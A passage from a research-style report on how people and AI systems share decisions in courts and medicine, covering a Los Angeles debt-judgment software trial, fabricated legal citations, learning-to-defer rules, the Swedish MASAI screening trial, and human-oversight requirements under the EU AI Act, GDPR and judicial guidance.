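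Fok and Weld's argument predicts this pattern, but the trial doesn't show that the citations caused it, because Worledge and colleagues report no group that saw the recommendations without citations. Students who accepted every recommendation would also have gained most on the requirements where the software outperformed them most.

Students with the software were more accurate than the software alone on six of the seven requirements. This would be synergy, but the average advantage was only about one percentage point and was not statistically significant. The result is still better than in the trials described earlier, where doctors with a language model fell well short of the model alone. One possible reason is that the students could compare each recommendation with the evidence for it. Another is that they started much closer to the software's accuracy than the doctors did to the model's.

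The students caught most of the software's mistakes. To estimate over-reliance, the researchers took the requirements where the software was wrong and compared students who had seen its recommendation with students who hadn't. Those who had seen it generally got slightly fewer of these requirements right. The software was wrong in only about 100 of some 1,400 requirement decisions, so this loss was small compared with the gain from its right answers.

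Much of the improvement came from students approving more of the sound claims. When unaided students rejected a file because of the last payment date, they were right only 41 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for students with the software. The court's own staff have the opposite problem of approving flawed requests. In a sample of more than 90 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although 6 had defects serious enough to rule out judgment. The court therefore most needs to know whether the software helps reviewers find such defects, but the trial provides little evidence on this because it included so few of them. Students caught 8 of 11 without the software and 9 of 11 with it. The evidence is better for requests that sought more money than the complaint allowed. Students caught 11 of 18 of these without the software and 17 of 18 with it.

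Working conditions at the court also differ from the trial's. The court's attorneys have more experience than the students but only about four minutes for each case. With less time, they might find the software more useful, or they might stop opening the citations. All the students worked from an explicit checklist, which may have helped both groups, and the court does not normally use one. The trial also lasted a single session, so it couldn't show whether people check less once they are used to the software. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court that could answer some of these questions.

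### Legal drafting and research

In trials of other legal tasks, AI has saved time more clearly than it has improved quality. Worledge and colleagues summarise a 2024 trial by Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz, in which 59 law students completed drafting assignments. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work improved only slightly or not at all. In another 2024 experiment, Aileen Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to work through. Students whose copies had important passages highlighted by AI took 30 per cent less time, with no measurable loss of quality. Students who received AI summaries did not work faster or better.

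Ease of checking may explain the difference between highlights and summaries. A reader can see a highlighted passage in the original complaint, along with the text around it. To find out whether a summary has left something out, she has to read the complaint itself, so the summary saves her no time. Highlights and summaries differ in other ways that could also explain the result.

Checking a draft is harder than checking a payment date. An attorney can confirm a date from one page, but to confirm that a memo describes the law fairly, she has to know which cases it omits. Courts are nevertheless beginning to test tools that draft legal documents. The news organisation CalMatters reported in May 2026 that the Los Angeles court was testing Learned Hand, a system that drafts orders and research memos for judges. The company behind it had not published its accuracy and bias test results. The court's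 contract allows it to use the tool on motions to suppress evidence in criminal cases, but a spokesperson said that the court was testing it only on motions that judges had already decided.

One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that colleagues might get stuck on the tool's first analysis. The trials with law students don't show whether this happens, because they measured the speed and quality of the work, not whether a draft changed anyone's view of a case. Lawyers for the parties may not know to check a ruling for the kinds of mistake that language models make, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when AI has written the entire document.

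### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, including the names of the parties and a reference. Looking up the reference in a legal database takes a lawyer a minute or two, making it one of the quickest checks in legal work, but some lawyers still skip it. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of mistakes that litigants, lawyers and judges have made with AI. CalMatters put the total at "hundreds" in May 2026, including nearly 90 in Californian courts since August 2024. His database includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and doesn't show how many filings contained no such error.

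Judges have made similar mistakes. According to CalMatters, the United States Senate investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey whose decisions, drafted with generative AI, contained serious factual errors. The opposing lawyer and the judge can catch a false statement in a lawyer's brief before it affects the outcome, but one in a judge's order can take effect before anyone outside the judge's office has read it. Debt cases in Los Angeles have even less protection, because only 6 per cent of defendants respond to the claim.

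Fabricated citations can go unchecked even when checking is easy, because somebody has to think the check worth making. A citation gives little cause for doubt because it looks like the result of research. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations among the features that can make a language model seem authoritative, along with a confident tone and a well-structured answer. A lawyer may therefore see a citation and decide she doesn't need to verify the output, even though the citation should allow her to do so.

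If a model invents one citation in 100, a brief with 30 citations has about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one false one, assuming that the errors are independent. Checking them all would take an hour at two minutes each. But a lawyer who rarely finds a false citation may conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time, like the border officer who almost never sees a wrong match. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filings that cite non-existent cases, including a Los Angeles lawyer fined $10,000 in autumn 2025. Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts treat false citations as a failure of professional verification, not as an excusable fault in the tool.

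Software could take over this check. The Los Angeles debt software already discards quotations it can't find in the file, and a drafting tool could do the same with cases it can't find in a legal database. The remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. A real case may not support the argument, a quotation may leave out the next sentence, or a later court may have overruled the decision. The lawyer has to read the case to find these errors, and she may be less inclined to do so once the software has confirmed that the case exists.

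## Who decides which cases, and in what order

Close checking takes time, and the Los Angeles court has about four minutes for each debt file. It could give every file the same four minutes, or use software to pick out the files that most need a person. It also has to choose whether an attorney sees the software's answer before or after forming her own. The 2026 meta-analysis found that dividing the work was associated with better joint performance, but it does not show how a court should divide it.

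### How a deferral rule works

A deferral rule, which splits cases between the machine and a person, handles each case in four steps.

1. Estimate the chance that the machine's answer is wrong.
2. Estimate the chance that the person's answer would be wrong.
3. Add the cost of the person's time to her chance of error.
4. Send the case to whichever side has the lower total.

For a case with recorded facts *x*, the person therefore gets the case if

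*e*(person, *x*) + *c*(*x*) < *e*(machine, *x*)

where *e* is the chance of error and *c* is the cost of her time, measured in errors. If a court would accept one extra error to save 20 attorney reviews, each review costs 1/20, or 5 percentage points. The table applies the rule to three invented debt files.

| File | Software's chance of error | Attorney's chance of error | Attorney's error plus time | Goes to |
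|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly typed declaration | 8% | 5% | 10% | Software |
| Debt resold three times | 30% | 12% | 17% | Attorney |
| Long table of figures, badly scanned | 25% | 35% | 40% | Software |

The attorney is slightly better than the software on the typed declaration, but not by enough to justify her time. The software is unreliable on the scanned table, but an attorney in a hurry is worse. With 100 files of each kind, the rule results in 45 errors and requires 100 attorney reviews. Attorneys working alone would make 52 errors in 300 reviews, and the software alone would make 63 errors.

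An older method, rejection learning, uses only the machine's chance of error and passes a case to a person whenever that chance is above a fixed limit. With a limit of 20 per cent, the scanned tables would go to the attorney, and the total would rise to 55 errors.

Deferral only finds the better of two options, and both can be bad. The chance of error on the scanned table is one in four, so the court should probably ask the creditor for a legible copy. The example also treats all errors as equally harmful. A court that worries more about wrongful approvals can multiply the chance of each error by the harm that error would do.

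### Learning to defer

Rejection learning dates back to Chow's work in 1957. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", in which the program also learns where the person tends to make mistakes. Suppose a program is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to the doctor, but if she is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the program's answer.

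Madras and colleagues tested the method on the records of about 11,000 American defendants, using one program to predict who would reoffend and a second to stand in for a human judge. The second program was also given information about whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. In one version, the researchers reversed the simulated judge's answers for younger defendants 30 per cent of the time. This judge was less accurate overall than the first program, yet the best combination of the two beat both, because the rule sent the judge more of the older defendants. A real judge can't know who will commit a violent crime, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't estimate what a court would gain.

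Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that comparing the two chances of error, as in the steps above, gives the fewest errors possible if the estimates are right. Their method also treats "pass to the person" as one more answer the model can give, and trains it together with the ordinary answers. This lets a simple model specialise. If attorneys already handle resold debts well, its training can focus on the files it will keep. A simple model trained to answer every file before anyone considered the attorneys might be mediocre at all of them.

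More recent research considers several experts with different strengths. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes methods for assigning each case to the most suitable one. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests one such method on photographs that people had already labelled, with the labels grouped to represent three experts. The method was compared with a rule that let the software label a photograph if it was at least 50 per cent confident and otherwise picked an expert at random. The new method was more accurate and had a lower total cost, partly because it chose better experts. But because the test used recorded answers, it could not show whether experts would get tired, or whether they would change their habits if the software left them only the difficult cases.

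*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports an experiment with live participants, though it studies advice rather than full deferral. Participants do eight tasks, and for one group the AI gives no advice on two of them. All the advice is correct, so any difference in how readily the groups accept it must come from the gaps. This matters because people may take silence to mean that a case is easy or that the system is unreliable. The researchers deliberately did not tie the gaps to the AI's uncertainty, so the experiment does not test whether a rule can pick the right cases for withholding advice.

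Deferral also depends on records of past cases that show both the person's answer and the right one. Once a court leaves some files to the software, the software gets no new data on how attorneys would decide them. Its estimates will go out of date unless attorneys keep deciding a random sample of those files.

### Before or after the advice

When a person does decide a case, her answer can be affected by whether she sees the AI's output before or after making her own judgement. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing the output, and could then revise them.

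The AI gave a probability for each finding and a red triangle if the probability was at least 60 per cent. Radiologists who saw the output from the start marked 20 per cent of findings just below that threshold as present and 48 per cent of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. Among radiologists who decided before seeing it, the jump was 15 points, from 25 to 40 per cent. They hardly ever revised their answers afterwards, so most of their jump must reflect real differences between the X-rays. The 13-point difference between the two groups' jumps is a rough estimate of how much seeing the red triangle early swayed people.

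Early advice had more influence, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the clearest ground truth, when the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output first were right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for those who decided first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62 and 66 per cent. Overall accuracy was 91 per cent for those who saw the output first, 90 per cent for those who decided first, and 94 per cent for the AI alone. Overall accuracy looks high because only 7 per cent of the findings were present, so marking none would have scored 93 per cent.

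Those who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. That was about 5 per cent of the cases in which they disagreed with the AI. They also rated the AI as less useful. Deciding first therefore preserved their wrong answers as well as their right ones. The kidney specialists described earlier revised their answers more readily. In the trial that gave doctors a customised GPT-4, the order made little difference.

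Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three cognitive forcing methods, which make people think before they accept advice. Participants either answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer, had to click a button to see the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Two comparison groups saw its advice and an explanation immediately, and another group had no AI. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

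| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but it did not make them more accurate overall. Participants' accuracy rose by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that it fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. The method would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. That threshold is rough, because the small overall difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Still, an office with very accurate software might become less accurate if it applied the method to every case.

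Participants rated the forcing methods as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding mental work, yet they were also the ones who clearly trusted these designs less and were less willing to use them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

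The added time depends on the method. A 30-second wait for each of a dozen requirements would take six minutes, more than a Los Angeles attorney has for the whole file. Deciding first may add less time. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups, although individuals varied so much that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

An office can also have a person and an AI judge each case independently, so that nobody is asked to revise an answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues found that, in all of their datasets, this was more accurate than giving the AI's answer to the first person as advice. They attribute the gain to people's weak ability to tell right advice from wrong. The procedure takes a second person's time on each disagreement, and it can't correct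 a mistake that the first person and the AI share, because nobody looks at the case again.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best-tested division of labour in any profession is the one used in MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also advised the radiologists on the images, so the trial combined sorting with advice.

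This is a mild form of deferral, because the software decided how many people would look at an image, but at least one always did. Reading work fell by 44 per cent, from two readings per examination to about 1.12, so roughly one examination in eight had a second reader.

The interim analysis covered 80,033 women. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. In the later results already described, AI support raised detection by 29 per cent.

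Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some tumours would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a benefit. The most important check was the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include tumours that the readers missed. There were 12 per cent fewer with AI support, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the trial's aim was to show that AI support was no worse. The panel also reports a significant 6.7 per cent increase in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, with the same specificity in both groups.

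The trial can't show how much of the gain came from sorting and how much from the advice on the images. One radiologist still read the low-scoring examinations because some of them contain cancer. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers found by screening. The other 13 per cent were in examinations that only one radiologist would read under the Swedish rule. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, so a software update can change who gets a second reader even if the written rule stays the same.

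*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This method worked better than conventional reading. It protects radiologists from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it still requires two human readings.

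### Advice from several AI systems

Instead of adding a second person, an office could consult more AI systems. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people in Japan. Each judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting either a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, saw advice and reasons from one, three or five AI advisers, then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

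Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 per cent on the dating task. The number of advisers made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, the task closest to a court's work. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Participants responded strongly to agreement among the advisers. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

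| Task | Accepted right majority: unanimous | Accepted right majority: two to one | Kept own right answer: unanimous | Kept own right answer: two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When all the advisers agreed, people were more likely to accept correct answers but also to abandon correct answers of their own. On the reoffending task, a single dissenter among five advisers cut the rate at which people switched to the majority's answer from 67 to 38 per cent. When the advisers split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

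Tsuchiya and Baba see this partly as conformity, and some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. But average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and giving the advisers names and faces did not change how often people followed them. Following a unanimous panel can also be sensible. If three advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time and make independent errors, they are right about 93 per cent of the time when they all agree. When they split two to one, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser.

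However, the advisers' agreement adds much less if they share most of their mistakes, as the two face recognition models described earlier did. A court should test how often the systems are wrong on the same cases before showing its attorneys several answers.

### Sorting cases in a court

Software can most safely sort questions that have a checkable answer and a long record of past decisions. In the debt files, these include whether the declaration is signed and whether the amount requested matches the complaint. Bail is much less suitable, because a court never learns how jailed defendants would have behaved. Sentencing is less suitable still, since judges disagree about what a sentence is for.

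Average accuracy is a poor basis for sorting even the debt files. In the default-judgment trial, the software alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, so a rule based on average accuracy would send every file to the software. The court would need to find which kinds of file its attorneys judge better, and allow for the greater harm of a wrongful approval.

The Swedish trial suggests a more cautious approach, in which software determines how much attention each file gets but a person still reads every one. In the earlier example, the software flags 126 of 1,000 files and catches 30 of the 40 defective ones. Reading all the files at four minutes each takes 4,000 minutes. In the same time, the court could spend ten minutes on each flagged file and just over three on each of the others. The 30 flagged defective files would get a much closer look, but the 10 that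 the software missed would get slightly less time than before.

### The objection that routing is already a decision

Those 10 files illustrate an objection to sorting by machine. Sending a file to the quick queue is in effect a judgement that it is probably sound. The debtor gets less protection, without a hearing or reasons, and may never learn that it happened. A formal rule that a person makes every final decision doesn't answer the objection, because the routing has already affected how carefully she will review the file.

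Routing can also treat groups differently. In simulations by Madras and colleagues, the software counteracted a judge's bias by passing cases to the judge at different rates for Black defendants and others. This made the system's results fairer, but a court that did the same would be using race to help decide who got a human judge. A defendant could reasonably object to that even if it reduced errors.

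The reply is that a court with limited time can't avoid routing. Giving every file four minutes is also a choice, and it disadvantages debtors whose files need ten. Clerks and judges already decide informally which files to read closely, and nobody records how often they choose badly. A written rule at least lets the court measure its mistakes and lets outsiders challenge them.

This reply justifies routing only if the court treats routing as a decision that needs its own safeguards. The court could publish the rule, let a party ask for a full review, and report error rates for different groups. It also needs a way to find missed defects, just as the interval cancers in Sweden revealed what the readers had missed. Attorneys could fully review a random sample of files from the quick queue without knowing which queue they came from. If they found no defects in 300 files, the court could be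 about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 files in that queue was defective.

The reply is weaker when software decides cases alone, even where the law allows it. An attorney might still notice a forged record in the quick queue, but no attorney sees a file that goes only to software. The court could reduce this risk by letting software act alone only in the defendant's favour, for example by returning a request that lacks a signed declaration. The creditor can then correct the file and resubmit it, whereas a debtor who never answered the claim may not discover a wrongful judgment until money is taken from her wages.

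## Human oversight as a legal requirement

Many laws and court policies respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to make or supervise the decision. Human oversight means that someone supervises an AI system and is supposed to prevent or correct its mistakes. In practice, that person may only sign the decision, may have the power to change it, or may notice when it is wrong.

Suppose three attorneys each receive 100 outputs from the debt software, 10 of them wrong. Adams signs all 100 unread because the court can't issue a judgment without a signature. Baker has the power to reject any output and looks at every file, but she misses all 10 errors. Clark rejects 6 of the wrong outputs and 3 of the right ones. Adams and Baker each end up with 10 errors and Clark with 7. A court can check the signature to confirm that Adams signed, and read Baker's job description to confirm that she could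 intervene. It has to compare Clark's decisions with the right answers to learn that she detects errors.

### What the European AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, from deployers, who use them. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) include public authorities, so a court that uses an AI system is a deployer.

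The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. In courts, these are mainly systems meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, for example, classifies software that drafts judgments or payment orders as high-risk and software that only transcribes hearings as not high-risk. A European version of the Los Angeles debt software would probably be high-risk, because it assesses whether the evidence meets legal requirements. A requirement for human involvement does not by itself make a system low-risk, according to the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

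*Article 14*, in the version the European Commission publishes, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The Act calls this automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names. Its definition is broader than the one used in this report because it includes over-reliance from any cause.

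*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that a duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. A provider might try to comply by displaying a general warning, but such warnings had weak and mixed effects in the experiments described earlier. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could reasonably read "support" as including enough time, but the article sets no minimum.

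Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face seen on a security camera. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 4 per cent. The figure would be higher if the same lookalikes fooled both. EU or national law can waive the rule for police where it would be disproportionate, so it might not protect a suspect in Robert Williams's position.

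These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to AI systems used in courts from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Court AI systems already in service by December 2027 will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged.

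The Omnibus also weakened the Act's duty of AI literacy, which has applied to all providers and deployers since February 2025. As Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) explains, they originally had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. One reason the European Union gave for the change was the burden on smaller companies. A court might therefore meet the duty by offering a suitable course, even if some of its judges learned little from it.

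### The GDPR and solely automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. A separate directive covers criminal justice.

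Article 22 still applies to a decision if a person only signs it. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Under this approach, Adams's signature would probably not count as human involvement, but Baker's review probably would, even though she catches no errors.

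The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described them as still under negotiation.

### Guidance for judges

*Recital 61*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, says AI can support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Guidance outside the EU takes the same position. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the approach in England and Wales as "cautious but positive". Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully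 accountable. This goes further than Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to carry out such checks.

The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance on AI to the federal courts in July 2025. It allows judges and their staff to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and advises them to verify AI output independently. Judges and staff are accountable under the guidance for work they do with AI, and each court is encouraged to adopt its own policy. UNESCO published its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in December 2025. These non-binding guidelines also treat AI as an aid to judges rather than a replacement for them.

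### The argument for oversight

The safety argument behind these rules has four premises.

1. The overseer can recognise the system's errors.
2. She has the time and information to look for them.
3. She is free to depart from the output.
4. She answers for the result, which gives her a reason to take care.

If all four are true, she should correct many errors before they do harm.

Whether a human overseer can recognise errors depends on the task. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He already knew the answer and could tell whether the output was acceptable, according to his explanation quoted in Legal Cheek. A judge who asks about unfamiliar law can't check the output that way. Knowing that a system makes errors isn't enough to catch them either. Most of Carragher and Hancock's face-matching volunteers knew how accurate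 the system was, but they still accepted many of its errors.

Reviewers often have little time. A Los Angeles attorney with four minutes for a 55-page file has just over four seconds per page, and links to the evidence don't show her what the software missed.

The law generally lets judges reject AI advice, and the Dane County judge often did. Judges can be less free in practice if they fear blame for departing from a recommendation, as Albright's work in Kentucky suggests. This freedom also helps only if judges use it well, and most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did not.

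There is some evidence that accountability makes people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who had to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of automation bias than those who did not. But people answer for a mistake only if somebody discovers it, which is unlikely when the debtor never responds, as in most of the Los Angeles cases. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that human operators can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control.

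Weaknesses in these conditions compound. Suppose an attorney examines the evidence for half of the software's wrong outputs, recognises the error in 80 per cent of those, and overrides 90 per cent of the errors she recognises. She corrects 36 per cent of the wrong outputs (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). If she felt completely free to override the software, she would still correct only 40 per cent, but having time to examine every file equally well would double the figure to 72 per cent.

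### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require and, worse, that the requirement makes flawed algorithms look safe, so governments can adopt ones they could not otherwise justify. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker rather than on the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that built it.

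In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence before the Wisconsin Supreme Court because the judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings were a trade secret. The court allowed such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence, and required reports containing them to carry written warnings about their limits. The judge's discretion helped to justify using a score that the defendant could not fully examine, although nobody had to show that judges could tell when a COMPAS score was wrong.

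Green would require an agency to justify using a tool before adopting it, and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

The AI Act partly meets Green's objection. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and risk management, are applied. But the Act doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight remains difficult to define and that testing for compliance will be complex. England and Wales have moved some of the responsibility to the institution by giving a central steering group sole oversight of how courts develop, pilot and deploy AI tools. Green's proposal would also require public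 approval.

His evidence does not show that oversight is useless. The law students in the default-judgment trial caught most of the software's mistakes. But they had more time than the court's attorneys do, which supports his demand for testing oversight before an agency relies on it.

### Reasons for a human decision besides accuracy

The best reply to Green is that oversight also has purposes that error rates don't measure, such as dignity. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be liable to be judged. Unlike even the most accurate software, a judge who evicts a tenant could be a tenant herself and face eviction under the same law.

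Judges also owe the parties reasons. If a tenant loses because the court believes she damaged a carpet, she can see from the reasons what the court decided about her and whether it dealt with her evidence. She could learn neither from a score of 82 per cent for the landlord, even if it were well calibrated. Contestability, meaning a real chance to challenge the decision, depends partly on reasons and partly on access to someone with the power to change the result.

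None of these purposes requires a person to make every first decision. Software might write reasons that a party could use in an appeal to a human judge. Public attitudes may also change. Legal Cheek reports that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of civil justice in England and Wales, thinks people are likely to accept decisions made by AI in time. And if judges make five more errors per 100 cases than the software would, some parties lose cases they should have won. Dignity may justify accepting those extra errors when a court takes away someone's liberty, but the argument is weaker for a parking fine.

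These purposes also don't justify oversight that exists only on paper. A person who signs a file without reading it gives the party no more consideration than an automated decision would, and the signature conceals who or what made the decision.

### A correct draft and an unread file

In a hypothetical case, a tenant sues her former landlord to recover her £1,200 deposit. An AI system drafts a judgment that awards her £900 and lets the landlord keep £300 for a stained carpet. The judge signs it without opening the file. The draft is right about the facts and the law, and the judge would have reached the same result if she had read the whole file.

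Neither party lost money that the law entitled them to, but both lost a safeguard. If 5 in 100 such drafts are wrong and a careful judge would correct 3 of them without adding new errors, the parties faced a 5 per cent risk of a wrong judgment instead of 2 per cent. The added risk is a good reason to forbid the practice, but it doesn't fully explain what was wrong in this case, because the draft was correct.

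The tenant never got a hearing. She had written that the stain was there when she moved in, and she was entitled to have someone with the power to decide the case consider that. Software with no such power processed her statement, and the judge never read it.

The judgment also misrepresents how the court reached its decision. The tenant can still compare the written reasons with the evidence and appeal if they seem wrong. But she can't complain that no judge considered her case, because the signature suggests that one did.

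Judges have long signed drafts written by their clerks, but a clerk is a person who has usually read the file and can answer the judge's questions about it. A judge who signs a clerk's draft unread also fails the parties. The tenant did get the right answer quickly, which may matter more to her than a judge's attention. That could justify an openly automated procedure for small claims, if both sides agreed to it and could ask for a judge, but it doesn't justify telling them that a judge decided the case when she did not.

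Under the position statement for England and Wales, the judge would have failed in her duty to review and verify the draft. The judgment might also count as a solely automated decision under the GDPR. But the AI system's provider could have complied fully with Article 14 of the AI Act, because the system allowed the judge to check and reject its draft, even though she didn't.

The problem is harder when a judge reads the AI draft before the file. She has considered the case, but the draft may have influenced what she looked for. *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026) reports the Norwegian Bar Association's warning that a well-written and seemingly balanced draft can set the premises for the judge's analysis. The association opposes using AI to draft a court's assessments or reasons, though it might accept language editing once the judge has finished the text. In The Justice Gap's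 *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, the English judge Dame Victoria Sharp similarly says that judicial independence requires freedom from hidden influences that shape an answer before the judge has fully reasoned towards it.

The experiment with veterinary radiologists supports this concern, since advice influenced them more when they saw it before forming their own view. A court could have the judge write her own decision first and then use AI to look for gaps. The European Commission exempts some tools of this kind from the high-risk rules, allowing them to compare a judge's finished draft with the file and point out factual questions she has not addressed, as long as they don't suggest the answers. In the deposit case, such a tool could have shown the judge that her draft didn't mention the tenant's statement about the stain. The court would lose most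 of the time an AI draft saves, but the tenant would get the judge's own decision.

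## How people learn when to rely on an AI system

People overseeing an AI system can correct its errors only if they recognise them, and organisations usually try to teach this through training. Training can mean information about AI, warnings that people tend to over-rely on it, experience of its failures, or practice with outcome feedback, in which people learn the correct answer after each decision. Many courses combine these methods, but each can affect reliance differently.

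### What each kind of training could change

An attorney who learns that language models invent court cases knows to check the cases they cite. This could reduce her over-reliance without making her reject more correct answers. She would learn less about which outputs are wrong from a lesson on how developers build these models, so it might only make her more or less willing to accept all of them. A warning about automation bias has the same weakness, because she would learn that she may be accepting too much but not what to reject.

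Seeing a failure gives her more specific information. After seeing the software overlook an unsigned declaration, she may check signatures herself and catch the next one. But she may also lose confidence in the software's other findings and start rejecting correct ones, as Dietvorst's participants became less willing to use a statistical model after watching it make mistakes. Outcome feedback could change all four cells of the reliance table, since it shows her the correct outputs she rejected as well as the wrong ones she accepted.

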